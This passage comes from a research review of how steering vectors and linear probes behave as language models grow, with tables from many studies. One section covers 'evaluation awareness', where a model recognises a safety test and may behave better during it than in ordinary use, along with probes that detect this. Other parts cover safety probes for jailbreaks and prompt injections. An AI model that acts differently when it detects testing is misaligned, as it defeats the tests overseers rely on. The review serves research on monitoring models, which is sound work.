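| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 71% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The success rate rises with each increase in model size in both families. The smallest models also needed stronger steering, the reverse of what Hao and colleagues found in Llama 3. A strength of 1 here is the full distance between two tools' averages in a given model, so it adapts to each model better than a raw multiplier. In models of 4B parameters and above, half of the calls had switched tools by a strength of 0.50 to 0.61, at or just past the midpoint between the two tools.

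Gemma 3 270M did not respond at any strength up to 3, but it could not do the task even without steering. Its unsteered calls were right for 14 of the 210 pairs, the same score as naming one tool for every request. The other small models often chose correctly without steering, and their response rates are still lower when only those cases are counted (third column). So a lack of basic ability explains the 270M result but not the rest of the trend.

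Most of the gain comes below about 12B parameters, but the test has little room to measure further gains above that size. Four of the 15 tool names start with "get", and steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the name, so it cannot switch the model between these four tools. At most 165 of the 210 switches (79%) are possible, and the best models nearly reached this limit.

The trend is also less steady with more realistic tools. On a set of airline tools, the four Gemma models from 1B to 27B switched 60%, 57%, 70% and 47% of calls. On a set of retail tools, the five Qwen3 models rose from 23% at 0.6B to 77% at 8B, then fell to 37% at 14B. Each of these figures comes from only 30 pairs. Post-training probably doesn't fully explain the main trend, because the 27B Gemma base model switched 62% of calls in the main test and the 4B base model only 27%. Differences in training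 data remain a possible cause.

Wu and colleagues steered at the last layer in this test, so no later layer could counteract the steering. The result supports the idea that larger models have better separated directions for tools, but it cannot show whether they also have more redundancy.

### Effects that changed sign in larger Qwen models

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) appears to show steering going wrong as Qwen3 models grow from 0.6B to 235B. The researchers steered six states that they call metacognitive, such as whether a prompt treats the question as a graded test or a casual one. They trained linear probes on pairs of prompts and used the probe weights as steering vectors. They scored each model's answers to school mathematics problems with formulas based on the text of the answers. The formula for graded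 tests, for example, rewards headings and mathematical notation and penalises contractions.

The table shows the score at a strength of +1 minus the score at −1, so a positive number is a change in the intended direction.

| State | 0.6B | 14B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded test | +0.06 | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| High ability | +0.14 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.44 |
| High stakes | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.49 |
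| Brief answer | +0.27 | −0.14 | +0.44 | +1.13 |
| Expert audience | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Strictly factual answer | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.13 | −0.31 |

Steering changed the larger models' answers more, but not more reliably in the intended direction. The average absolute change grew from 0.10 at 0.6B to 0.48 at 235B, while the average signed change stayed between −0.06 and +0.10 at every size.

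These reversals are weak evidence, though. Li and colleagues used 200 questions for the 0.6B model but only 16 for the 14B and 30B models. Their most striking accuracy gain at 14B, from 25% to 44%, means 7 correct answers instead of 4. The unsteered 14B model solved 6 of the 16 problems and wrote about 147 words per answer, while the 30B model solved 14 and wrote about 500 words per answer. A limit on answer length may have cut the 14B model's answers short.

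The largest reversal, −0.50 for graded tests at 14B, is more likely a fault in the formula than a real reversal. Li and colleagues checked their formulas by telling each model that its answer would be graded. At 14B this instruction also lowered the score, by 0.21, so steering moved the answers in the same direction as the instruction. At 30B the instruction raised the score by 0.64 while steering lowered it, which is a real conflict, but again on 16 questions.

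Steering strength is another problem, because every vector had a length of 1, whatever the length of the residual stream. Bhandari and Wade measured a stream length of 267 in Qwen2.5 7B, where a vector of length 1 would be under 0.4% of the stream. If the streams in Qwen3 are similarly long, many of these differences could be noise. The 30B model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not simply a larger version of the 14B model, which uses all of them.

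Li and colleagues also added all six vectors at once. One of the six scores moved as intended at 0.6B, three at 14B, five at 30B and four at 235B. They interpret this as better control in larger models. But six coin flips give five or more heads 11% of the time, so this trend is no more reliable than the reversals.

### How much depends on behaviour, family and size

None of these experiments varies behaviour, family and size together, so none can divide the variation among all three. Panickssery and colleagues' scores for seven behaviours in two sizes of Llama 2 allow a rough division between behaviour and size. If each swing is treated as the sum of a behaviour effect and a size effect, behaviour accounts for about 62% of the variation, size for 23%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 15%. The share for size is probably too high because it includes any difference in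 dose between the two models. However, the comparison covers only a doubling in size, and a wider range could give size a larger share.

Model family can matter as much as a several-fold change in size. Qwen3 1.7B switched tools more often than Gemma 3 4B or Llama 3.1 8B, and in the 17-model audit, Phi 3.8B moved more than four times as far as Qwen3 4B. Families differ in many ways, including training data, architecture and post-training, and Da Silva and colleagues found no single architectural difference that explained which models responded.

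Size seems to matter most among the smallest models, some of which can barely perform the task that steering is supposed to change. Between about 4B and 70B, average steerability usually varies less with size than it does between behaviours, and it doesn't consistently rise or fall as models get larger. It is still unknown whether larger models have fewer anti-steerable inputs, which are inputs that steering moves the wrong way. Researchers could test this by applying Tan and colleagues' method to every size in two or three families, with the same questions and matched doses, and reporting the share of anti-steerable inputs.

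## Whether linear probes read concepts better in larger models

Linear probes do not change the model, so unequal steering doses cannot distort a comparison between sizes. They also test part of the cleaner-directions prediction, because a concept that lies closer to a single direction should be easier to read. Probes read most of the tested concepts better in larger models. However, they locate well-known cities about equally well at every size, and two groups of researchers disagree about whether probes are better at detecting that a model is being tested when the model is larger.

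### How to score a probe

For a yes-or-no property, the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three test prompts (the positives) at 9, 6 and 4, and three ordinary prompts at 7, 3 and 1. The test prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

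A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with the sign reversed, so every test prompt scores below every ordinary one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it is easy to compare across models whose activations have different lengths.

For a quantity such as latitude, researchers usually report R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

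### Places and dates

The best-known early evidence on size comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of places, people, works of art and news headlines through the Llama 2 base models and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then fitted linear regressions to predict each place's coordinates or each item's date. These are the R² scores on names left out of the fitting, at 60% of each model's depth:

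| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Every score rises with each increase in model size. In all three models, nonlinear probes did little or no better than linear ones, so nonlinear representations that a linear probe misses probably don't explain the smaller models' lower scores.

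A probe can score well even if the model itself contains no map. If a model stored only the country of each place, the probe could learn a latitude for each country from its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time and asked the probe to locate the places in it. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, which would be 0.5 by chance. The error was more than double that of the ordinary test in every model, and it barely improved with size: it was 0.170 at 7B, 0.156 at 13B and 0.164 at 70B. For headlines from a year left out of training, the error fell from 0.264 at 7B to 0.200 at 70B.

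Wu and colleagues audited 17 models and found that probe accuracy did not rise with model size. Their probes predicted the latitude and longitude of 45 cities with R² scores between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and near zero when they shuffled the labels. The average R² for the two coordinates was 0.60 in Qwen3 0.6B and 0.48 in Qwen3-32B, and about 0.6 in both the 1B and the 70B Llama.

The two results are compatible. Gurnee and Tegmark used almost 40,000 places worldwide, while each probe in the audit fitted thousands of weights to 36 cities. The small number of cities probably limited the audit's scores more than the models did, and the audit would not have detected a rise of 0.03, like the one for places worldwide in Llama 2. Model size may also matter less for major cities, because even small models are trained on a lot of text about them. The relative gain in Llama 2 was largest for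 New York's schools, churches and other obscure places, about which a larger model has likely learned more.

### Whether models represent being tested

A model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that probes detect test prompts better in larger models, and that the improvement follows a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes per model family and found no power law.

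The studies used the same data and almost the same method. Both built their probes from 203 pairs of contrasting examples, with questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the probe direction. Both scored the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as a test or as ordinary use. They averaged the probe's score over the tokens of each prompt and reported the best layer.

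Manek's results were:

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
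| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 52% |

A 1B model had the highest score overall. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of one AUROC is about 0.025, so the small differences in the table could be noise. The drop from 3B to 7B in Qwen and the decline in Gemma are too large to be noise.

The two studies do not contradict each other about any particular model. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 and found that its scores did not rise with size, but they left the family out of their main analysis, partly because of this anomalous pattern and partly because they suspected that Qwen had seen evaluation data during training. Leaving it out makes the remaining trend look more general than it is.

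Manek checked in two ways whether the models had memorised the test questions. When given the first 60% of a test question, the Qwen models were no better than the others at reproducing the rest. Every model also predicted the test questions less well than similar ones from the same dataset. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the models may have read about AI testing in general.

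The evidence for a power law was thin even without Qwen. Chaudhary and colleagues list ten other models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one of GPT-OSS. They drew a smoothed line through the points but gave no exponent or measure of fit. Like Manek, they also chose the best layer on the same prompts they used for the final score. This slightly favours larger models, which have more layers to choose from.

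They also scored each layer by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, so 0.2 counted as much as 0.8. Manek reports the highest AUROC. Unless reversed layers were flipped first, this would miss a layer that separated the prompts well but with the sign reversed. Reversals are plausible because the direction comes from answer tokens but is applied to the whole prompt. Part of the decline in Gemma 2 could therefore come from the choice of score.

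The position of the best layers is a stronger reason to doubt both studies. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the best layer is the first of 48, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention. No information has moved between tokens at that point, so each vector depends only on its own token. The probe direction is then just a difference between the vectors for answer tokens such as "A" and "B", and a prompt's score depends only on which tokens it contains. The probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.754. A difference in wording between the two kinds of prompt explains this better than Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the test context more abstractly and therefore earlier. The vectors contain nothing about the rest of the prompt, so they cannot represent its context.

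A probe can also separate test prompts from ordinary ones by layout alone, because test prompts often look like benchmark questions and ordinary ones like chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) controls for this by including tests written as casual conversation and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), standard probes trained on benchmark and chat prompts mainly track format, but training on pairs that separate format from context recovers a genuine signal. Neither Manek nor Chaudhary and colleagues controlled for format in this way.

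Li and colleagues found that steering effects changed sign in larger Qwen3 models, but that probes improved with size. Their probe for graded tests was 71% accurate at 0.6B, 86% at 14B and 100% at 30B and 235B. But one prompt in each pair stated that the answer would be scored and the other that a friend was asking casually, so the probe could tell them apart by wording alone. The probe was also only 71% accurate in Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. That exception is weak evidence because all six Scout scores match multiples of one seventh, which suggests a test set of only seven or fourteen examples.

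These results contradict a power law that holds across model families, but they are consistent with Manek's narrower claim that scores on this benchmark do not rise steadily with size in at least two families. The evidence that the representation moves to earlier layers in larger models is much weaker. It is still unclear whether larger models are better at representing that they are being tested, because none of these probes clearly separates that representation from the wording or format of the prompt.

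### A scaling law for safety probes

With better data, Wu and Wei (2026) found a much more regular trend. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, they asked whether developers can predict a probe's performance from the model's size and the number of labelled examples. They probed 20 base models from five families: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, three of Ministral 3 and two of OLMo 3. The six tasks were detecting false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data the model reads).

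Each example has a twin that differs only in the words that decide the label. For instance, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false twin ends with "United States Marine Corps" instead. The twins make it hard for a probe to succeed by spotting telltale words. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that used only the words, not their order, reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00.

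The six tasks overlap, however. The sycophancy task reuses facts from the truth task, and its label is whether the user's claim is false. The jailbreak and prompt-injection tasks reuse the harmful requests.

Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on between 32 and a million labels. One reads only the last token at one layer, and the other, called CC++, reads every token at every layer. They measured error as E = 1 − AUROC and described it with two equations:

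E(N) = A × N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. E(N) is the floor, the error that remains with plenty of labels. In the second equation, the error starts at 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, and falls towards the floor as D grows. For the CC++ probe on the truth task in Qwen2.5, A is 0.147, α is 0.216 and B is about 3,400.

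With a million labels, the measured error fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B model to 0.056 in the 72B model. Each doubling in model size lowers the predicted error floor by about 14% (a factor of 2^(−0.216)). The first equation explains 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, and every model is within 0.012 of the curve. The second equation fits less closely and, over 70 combinations of model and number of labels, was typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115.

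### How size substitutes for labels

Labels and size enter the second equation only through D√N. Since √10 is about 3.2, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 3.2 times fewer labels to cover the same share of the distance from guessing to its floor. For example:

- A 1B model has a floor of 0.147. With 3,400 labels, D√N equals B, so the probe has covered half the distance from 0.5 and its error is about 0.32.
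- A 10B model has a floor of 0.089. It covers half the distance with only 3,400/3.16, or about 1,075, labels, and its error is then about 0.29.
- If the 10B model also gets 3,400 labels, it covers 76% of the distance and its error is about 0.19.

The larger model gains in two ways, because it approaches its floor with fewer labels and the floor itself is lower.

The square-root relationship holds only on average. For example, Qwen2.5 7B needed about 2,100 labels to get halfway, more than twice as many as the 3B model. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary for the CC++ probe on the truth task, it ranged from 0.11 in Ministral 3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5. Making a model ten times larger would then have the same effect as using 1.3 to 4.4 times as many labels.

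Because error has a floor, AUROC has a ceiling that more labels cannot raise. For this probe and task, the ceiling is 0.853 at 1B and 0.911 at 10B. A developer with a 1B model who needs 0.90 therefore has to monitor a larger model or use a different probe. Wu and Wei checked the formula on 84 combinations of task, target and Qwen2.5 model. In 80 of them, it correctly predicted whether the probe would reach the target with a million labels.

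The formula also implies that the ceiling keeps rising towards 1 as models grow. When Wu and Wei fitted other formulas that allow some error to remain at any size, the remaining error was at most 0.002. But their largest model had 72 billion parameters, so any conclusion about larger models is an extrapolation.

### How far the law carries over

Error fell with model size for both kinds of probe in all 30 combinations of task and model family, but at different rates. On the truth task, doubling the model size cut the CC++ probe's error by 24% in Qwen3.5 and by 7% in Ministral 3. Formulas fitted to smaller models predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, while a straight line through the two largest models in the fit did so in 54%.

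These results help explain why the studies of test prompts were hard to interpret. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring sizes of Qwen2.5, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so a real improvement could look like a decline. α stabilised only when the fit included about four sizes spanning a tenfold range. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B did worse than the overall trend, and in Manek's study each also scored lower than the next smaller model. Neither is simply a scaled-up copy of that smaller model, because the 7B has fewer layers than the 3B and the 32B is no wider than the 14B.

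The best layers also differed from those in Manek's study. On the truth task, the last-token probe worked best 64% to 80% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model, and on the first layer it performed close to chance. This supports the suspicion that the early peaks for test prompts came from vocabulary, which the twins control for.

The main results cover base models, but the trend holds after post-training too. Probes on the truth task had lower errors in all seven Qwen2.5 Instruct models than in the matching base models, and the errors fell with model size at about the same rate.

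### What a higher score can mean

A probe may do better in a larger model because the smaller one lacks the concept. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to identify which of several items in a prompt belonged with the one being asked about. Accuracy was close to chance in Pythia 160M and 410M, but varied only from 0.65 to 0.71 across the Pythia models with 1B or more parameters. Missing knowledge could also explain part of the trend on the truth task, since many of its facts are obscure and a probe cannot read a fact the model never learned.

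Better scores can also come from a cleaner direction. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) probed 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe was the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the same calculation that CAA uses. Li and Kim fitted it to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on 67 other sets of sentences. It succeeded on 13% of the sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest.

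All 25 models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability more often than chance, so even the smallest had some knowledge of grammar. In small models, comparing probabilities identified the grammatical sentence up to 13 percentage points more often than comparing probe scores did. In larger models the gap closed, and in some the probe was up to 7 points better. The small models apparently had knowledge that a single direction did not capture. But Li and Kim probed only the final layer, which may suit some models better than others.

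Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one token at one layer with a probe that reads every token and layer. With a million labels on the truth task, the second probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models. In the larger models, almost everything the second probe could find was already available at a single token and layer.

Finally, a wider residual stream can make two groups easier to separate without making any one direction cleaner. Suppose a cue separates the groups' averages by half a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. Adding up 16 independent cues of that strength separates the averages by two standard deviations and gives an AUROC of 0.92. A larger model could therefore score better only because it has more weak cues to combine. Wu and Wei's data do not rule this out. Across their 20 models, width predicted probe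 error about as well as parameter count did on the six tasks together, and slightly better on the truth task.

A probe can score well by memorising words. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). If a probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its high score is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, although their twins limit the problem. A probe that passes may still combine cues that the model never uses, so researchers have also run causal tests on directions for truth.

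## Whether directions that can be read also control behaviour

Two studies have measured both how well a concept can be read and how much steering along its direction changes the output, at several model sizes. In Llama 2, more methods found a working direction at 70B than at 13B, but the best direction at 70B was hardly any stronger than the best at 13B. In Pythia, the output layer could read more concepts in larger models, but steering had no more effect at 6.9B than at 410M.

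### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested in *The Geometry of Truth* whether Llama 2 represents the truth of a statement along a direction, and whether it uses that direction to answer. They gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and had it label the new statement TRUE or FALSE. Earlier tests had suggested that information about the whole statement is concentrated at its last word and the punctuation after it, so they shifted the activations there along that direction.

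Three methods were used to look for truth directions: logistic regression, the difference of means between true and false statements (calculated as in CAA), and contrast-consistent search. The last method uses no labels. It pairs each statement with its opposite and finds a direction along which the two are far apart.

The training statements were about cities or the sizes of numbers, so a direction had to carry over to Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark measured its effect with the normalised indirect effect (NIE). To turn false statements into true ones, it is

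NIE = (S − F) / (T − F)

T is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true statements, F is the average for false ones, and S is the average for false ones after the push. If T is 0.6, F is −0.4 and S is 0.3, the NIE is 0.7/1.0, or 0.7. A value of 0 means that the push left the average for false statements unchanged, and 1 means that it raised that average to the level for true statements. For the opposite push, T and F swap places.

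In the table, the first number in each pair is for turning false statements true, and the second for turning true statements false.

| Training statements | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
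| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Contrast-consistent search | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.57, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

Across all four sets of true and false statements, the average for logistic regression rose from 0.24 at 13B to 0.79 at 70B. The average for the difference of means rose only from 0.72 to 0.83. That rise came entirely from the combined number statements, without which the average was 0.83 at 13B and 0.82 at 70B. The best result for turning false statements true fell from 0.85 at 13B to 0.81 at 70B, although both scores left room for improvement.

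The number statements do point to a real change with size. Marks and Tegmark's plots show that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate true from false in opposite directions at 13B, but in the same direction at 70B. If the difference between true and false is (1, 3) for one set and (1, −3) for the other, the average difference is (1, 0), which is less than a third as long as either. This average may be a good direction for reading truth, because it keeps only what the two sets share, but it steers the model only weakly. This could explain why adding the "smaller than" statements improved the probes but weakened the interventions, a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. The change with size also fits the cleaner-directions prediction, though the evidence comes from only one pair of datasets in two models.

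### How much of the rise comes from the test

The length of the push may explain part of logistic regression's gain. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, according to the probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Suppose the difference of means is (4, 3), which has length 5, and a probe reads only the second coordinate. A push of (0, 3), with length 3, is then enough. A logistic-regression push is therefore never longer than the difference of means from the same data, and it gets shorter as the angle between them grows. If that angle was smaller at 70B, the logistic-regression push was also longer there relative to the difference of means.

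Where the push was applied may have reduced its effect on the larger model. The 70B model gathered information at the punctuation for statements about cities but not for the Spanish ones, so a push there may have missed part of what the model used.

The test also doesn't isolate truth. The direction in the table's last row came from text with no truth value that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, but it had an NIE of 0.70 for making the 13B model treat false statements as true. Among the Spanish statements, true ones were much more probable as text than false ones (r = 0.95), so pushing the model towards probable text could have a similar effect.

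These results are mostly of historical interest because they cover two sizes of a model family from 2023. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) extended the work on reading truth to models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but did not test whether the directions affected the models' behaviour.

### Why the best probe is often a weak push

Newer models show the same gap between probes and the difference of means, even when the pushes are matched. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the two:

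w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, and Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group. When λ is small, the direction tilts away from coordinates that vary a lot, which helps a probe. As λ grows, it approaches Δμ. For example, suppose Δμ is (2, 1) and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. With λ = 0, the direction is proportional to (0.5, 1), so the noisier first coordinate counts for less. With λ = 100, it is almost parallel to (2, 1).

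Researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B with directions from probes and from the difference of means, at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the probe directions moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

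A higher probe score in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model is easier to steer. The three models come from different families and are close in size, so the experiment can't show whether the gap closes at 70B, as it nearly did in Llama 2.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) describes the effect of a small push as the product of three factors. Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's words can gain probability in the current context. Alignment is how well the change favours those words over others. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes. Restricting probes to directions with high capacity improved their steering by 17% to 118% and lowered their accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3%.

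Model size can also affect steering through responsiveness, which is √(q(1 − q)) when the concept's words have a total probability of q. Responsiveness falls from 0.30 to 0.10 when q falls from 10% to 1%. So if a larger model is more certain of a different answer, an equally good direction could have a third of the effect. This would look like resistance to steering even if the model had no redundancy.

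Some directions that probes read perfectly have almost no effect on behaviour. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth every time, but steering along its direction raised the rate of true answers only from about 0.20 to between 0.214 and 0.226 over an eightfold range of strengths. These strengths were all small, so stronger steering might still have worked.

A more general truth direction may also be better for reading than for steering. Marks and Tegmark argued that larger models represent truth more abstractly, across more subjects. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that domain-specific directions steered an 8B Llama model's answers much better than general ones. If this holds in larger models, a more abstract representation of truth would help people monitor a model more than control it.

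### How a truth direction can arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained only to predict text learn to mark statements as true or false because false statements tend to appear together. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. Detecting one false claim can therefore help a model predict the next.

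One test of the idea used a one-layer transformer trained on made-up facts. Each training example held two subjects with their attributes, and either both attributes were correct or both were random. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe started to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer when a false statement came before it.

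The model detects a false statement by comparing the attribute it predicts with the one in the text. If the two match, their vectors largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. The transformer then rescales every vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose one coordinate is always 1, and the rest of the vector has length 1 after a true statement and 2 after a false one. The total lengths are √2 and √5. After rescaling to length 1, the constant coordinate becomes 0.71 for the true statement and 0.45 for the false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

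Real models only partly follow this account. In Llama 3 8B, false sentences earlier in the prompt made the correct answer less likely, and adding the difference of means tended to make it more likely again. In Pythia 6.9B, memorisation also rose quickly during training and the truth signal rose more slowly, but the two phases overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling created the signal in that model.

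If the account is broadly right, a model's truth direction depends on how many facts it has memorised, and therefore on its training as well as its size. Two models of the same size could differ in how well they represent truth, and a larger model could have a better truth direction just because it has memorised more facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers on real facts. All of the models memorised the facts at about the same rate and then developed a truth signal, so the effect does not require a large model.

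### Predicting steering from the output layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposed a way to predict which concepts will respond to steering. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. The method measures linear accessibility, the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first in the entire vocabulary. If this happens for 30 of 100 prompts at layer 20, linear accessibility at that layer is 0.30.

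Billa also trained a nonlinear probe at each layer, and distinguishes three regimes:

- If neither the nonlinear probe nor the output layer finds the answer, the model has not yet represented the concept at that layer, and no steering method should work.
- If only the nonlinear probe finds it, the concept is present but out of line with the output, and steering with a difference of means should fail.
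- If the output layer finds it too, steering with a difference of means should work.

Alignment with the output matters because the effect of adding a vector d to an activation h is roughly

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

where C is the output layer. If C(d) gives the target word a high score, the push makes that word more likely. The direction for odd and even numbers in Gemma 2 2B fails this test. When Billa applied the output layer to it, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than the target word, and steering raised that word's probability by less than one percentage point.

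An ordinary linear probe's accuracy at a layer does not show whether steering will work there. In Gemma 2 2B, a logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. On sequences such as days and months, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

To compare concepts, Billa wrote prompts for 25 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia. Across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a concept's highest linear accessibility and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored about zero on both measures. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three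 models.

The rule also has exceptions. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using vectors taken from prompts with worked examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector at layer 4 made the model name the right capital city 88% of the time. When the output layer was applied to the unsteered model's activations, the right answer was among the top ten guesses for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked in 10 where the answer could not be read through the output layer, and failed in only 3 where it could.

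A likely reason is that the two studies used vectors that do different things. Billa's vectors push towards one answer, such as "Asia". Nadaf's vectors push the model to carry out a task, such as naming a capital, and later layers work out the answer. Billa's formula leaves out those layers, so it should work best for single answers and for steering late in the model.

### Steering in Pythia from 160M to 6.9B

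Billa also compared five sizes of Pythia on 23 of the concept pairs:

| Measure | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average highest linear accessibility | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| "Steerable" concepts, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Billa reports that the number of steerable concepts and the average effect of steering both grew with model size and levelled off after 2.8B parameters. The paper counts a concept as steerable if its linear accessibility exceeded 0.1 at some layer. The second row therefore shows that larger models represent more of these concepts in line with their output, but it does not count the concepts that responded to steering.

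The third row measures steering itself. The average effect rose from 0.011 to 0.037, but the whole increase came between the two smallest models. The effect was almost the same at 6.9B as at 410M, although the larger model has about 17 times as many parameters. Even if all of the effect came from the concepts counted as steerable, the average for those concepts would fall from 0.146 at 410M to 0.095 at 6.9B. The results therefore support the view that alignment with the output improves in larger models, but not that steering gets stronger beyond 410M.

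Differences in steering strength between models could hide a trend in either direction. Billa added the raw difference between the two groups' averages, and the length of such a vector relative to the residual stream varies between models, as the 17-model audit by Wu and colleagues found in Qwen3. The raw difference does adapt to each model in one way, since its length is the distance between that model's own averages.

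The levelling off after 2.8B may also be specific to Pythia. Ravfogel and colleagues point to reports that its models had too little training for their capacity, and a better-trained 7B model might have shown a further rise. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering between continents raised the target's probability by 0.77, so effects can be much larger in a model of similar size.

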